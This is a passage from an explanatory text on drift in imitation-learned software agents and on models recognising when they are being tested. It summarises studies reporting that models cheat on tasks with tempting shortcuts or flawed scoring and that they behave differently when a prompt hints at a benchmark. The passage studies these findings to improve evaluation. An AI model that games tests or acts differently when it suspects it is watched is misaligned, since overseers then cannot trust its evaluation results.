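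Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured the resulting drift in agents that fix software bugs over up to 80 turns. They trained two smaller models to copy recorded runs of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted ten problems 50 times.

After each turn, another network converted the whole history into 4,096 numbers. The researchers fitted one bell curve to the students' numbers and another to the demonstrator's, and calculated the *Fréchet distance* between them. For curves in one dimension, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, its usual squared form is

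$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

For the careful driver and the clumsier policy, which share a mean of zero, this gives $(0.2-0.5)^2 = 0.09$.

The distance between student and demonstrator dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between random groups of the demonstrator's own runs stayed very low, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the increase. But each bell curve was fitted to only ten histories, which is very few for 4,096 dimensions. The distance can also grow without any error, as when a student reads the right files in a different order.

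To cover these states, Lauffer and colleagues let the student begin a run and switched to the demonstrator at a random turn, up to the 30th. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the demonstrator then found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The demonstrator finishes the task, so automatic tests can check the result, whereas in DAgger an expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches.

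The researchers kept only runs that passed those tests and removed any with obvious loops, such as the same command three times in a row. They trained the student only on the demonstrator's turns. The table gives the share of problems the larger student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Additional training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
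| 961 corrected runs and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs and demonstrations, with loops left in | 36.4% |
| Corrected runs and demonstrations, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |

The corrected runs seem to help more than extra demonstrations, since training on 1,922 mixed runs gave a higher score than training on 3,000 demonstrations. The lead is only three points, though, and with 500 problems each score has a standard error of about two points. Lauffer and colleagues also report beating an earlier model of the same size, SWE-smith-LM-32B, which scored 36.4% when they ran it. Its developers had reported 40.2%, so the comparison depends on which score we use.

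The last row shows the risk of covering a learner's states carelessly. Training on the student's own turns removed almost the whole gain, even though every run had ended in a fix that passed the tests. Such a run can contain 20 bad turns before the demonstrator rescues it, and training on them teaches the student to repeat them.

The method doesn't have DAgger's guarantee. Once the demonstrator takes over, the states no longer come from the student alone. As the student improves, the recorded openings also resemble its behaviour less and less. The researchers suggest repeating the data collection in rounds.

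### When a model can recognise the test

Agents drift over long runs, so a short test may never reach the states that matter. In an account of safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI recommends tests whose runs match real use in distribution and length. The company had paused internal use of a new model after incidents and built new tests from the failures it had seen.

A test can also differ from real use in ways that the model notices. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of *alignment evaluations*, which test whether a model behaves as intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the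 properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Suppose that in 96% of its test runs, a model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure is like a detector's true positive rate, and we can learn little from it alone about how well the model separates tests from real use. We also need to know how often the model considers this possibility in real use. If it did so in 90% of ordinary tasks, the 96% rate in tests would be only slightly higher. Suppose instead that it did so in only 1% of ordinary tasks, and that one task in 1,000 were a test. Most of the tasks in which it considered the possibility would still be ordinary ones, just as most of a detector's alarms are false when OOD inputs are rare.

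The figure also would not show that the thought changed the model's behaviour, and it would make that harder to check. Only 40 of 1,000 test runs would lack the thought, and even if the model behaved well in all 40, the true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as 7%. Those 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways. Good behaviour in such a test would therefore be weaker evidence about real use than the number of runs suggests.

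*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real situations, using tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of the expected gap. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its score if the description was right and lowered it if the description was wrong. The models may have done badly because they guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

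*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a small experiment on a newer model that found a large effect in the other direction. The task included a deliberately tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. The added line is also a hint about what the test measures, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the fact that it is a test.

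The same post gives a reason not to trust low cheating rates too readily. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it, but did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark task with flawed scoring.

One way to narrow the gap is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking conversations from a recent deployment, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. These inputs should look much more like real use. But the earlier turns record what the old model wrote and how people responded to it. A new model that steers conversations differently will reach states that the recordings don't contain, just as a cloned policy reaches states that aren't in the careful driver's log.
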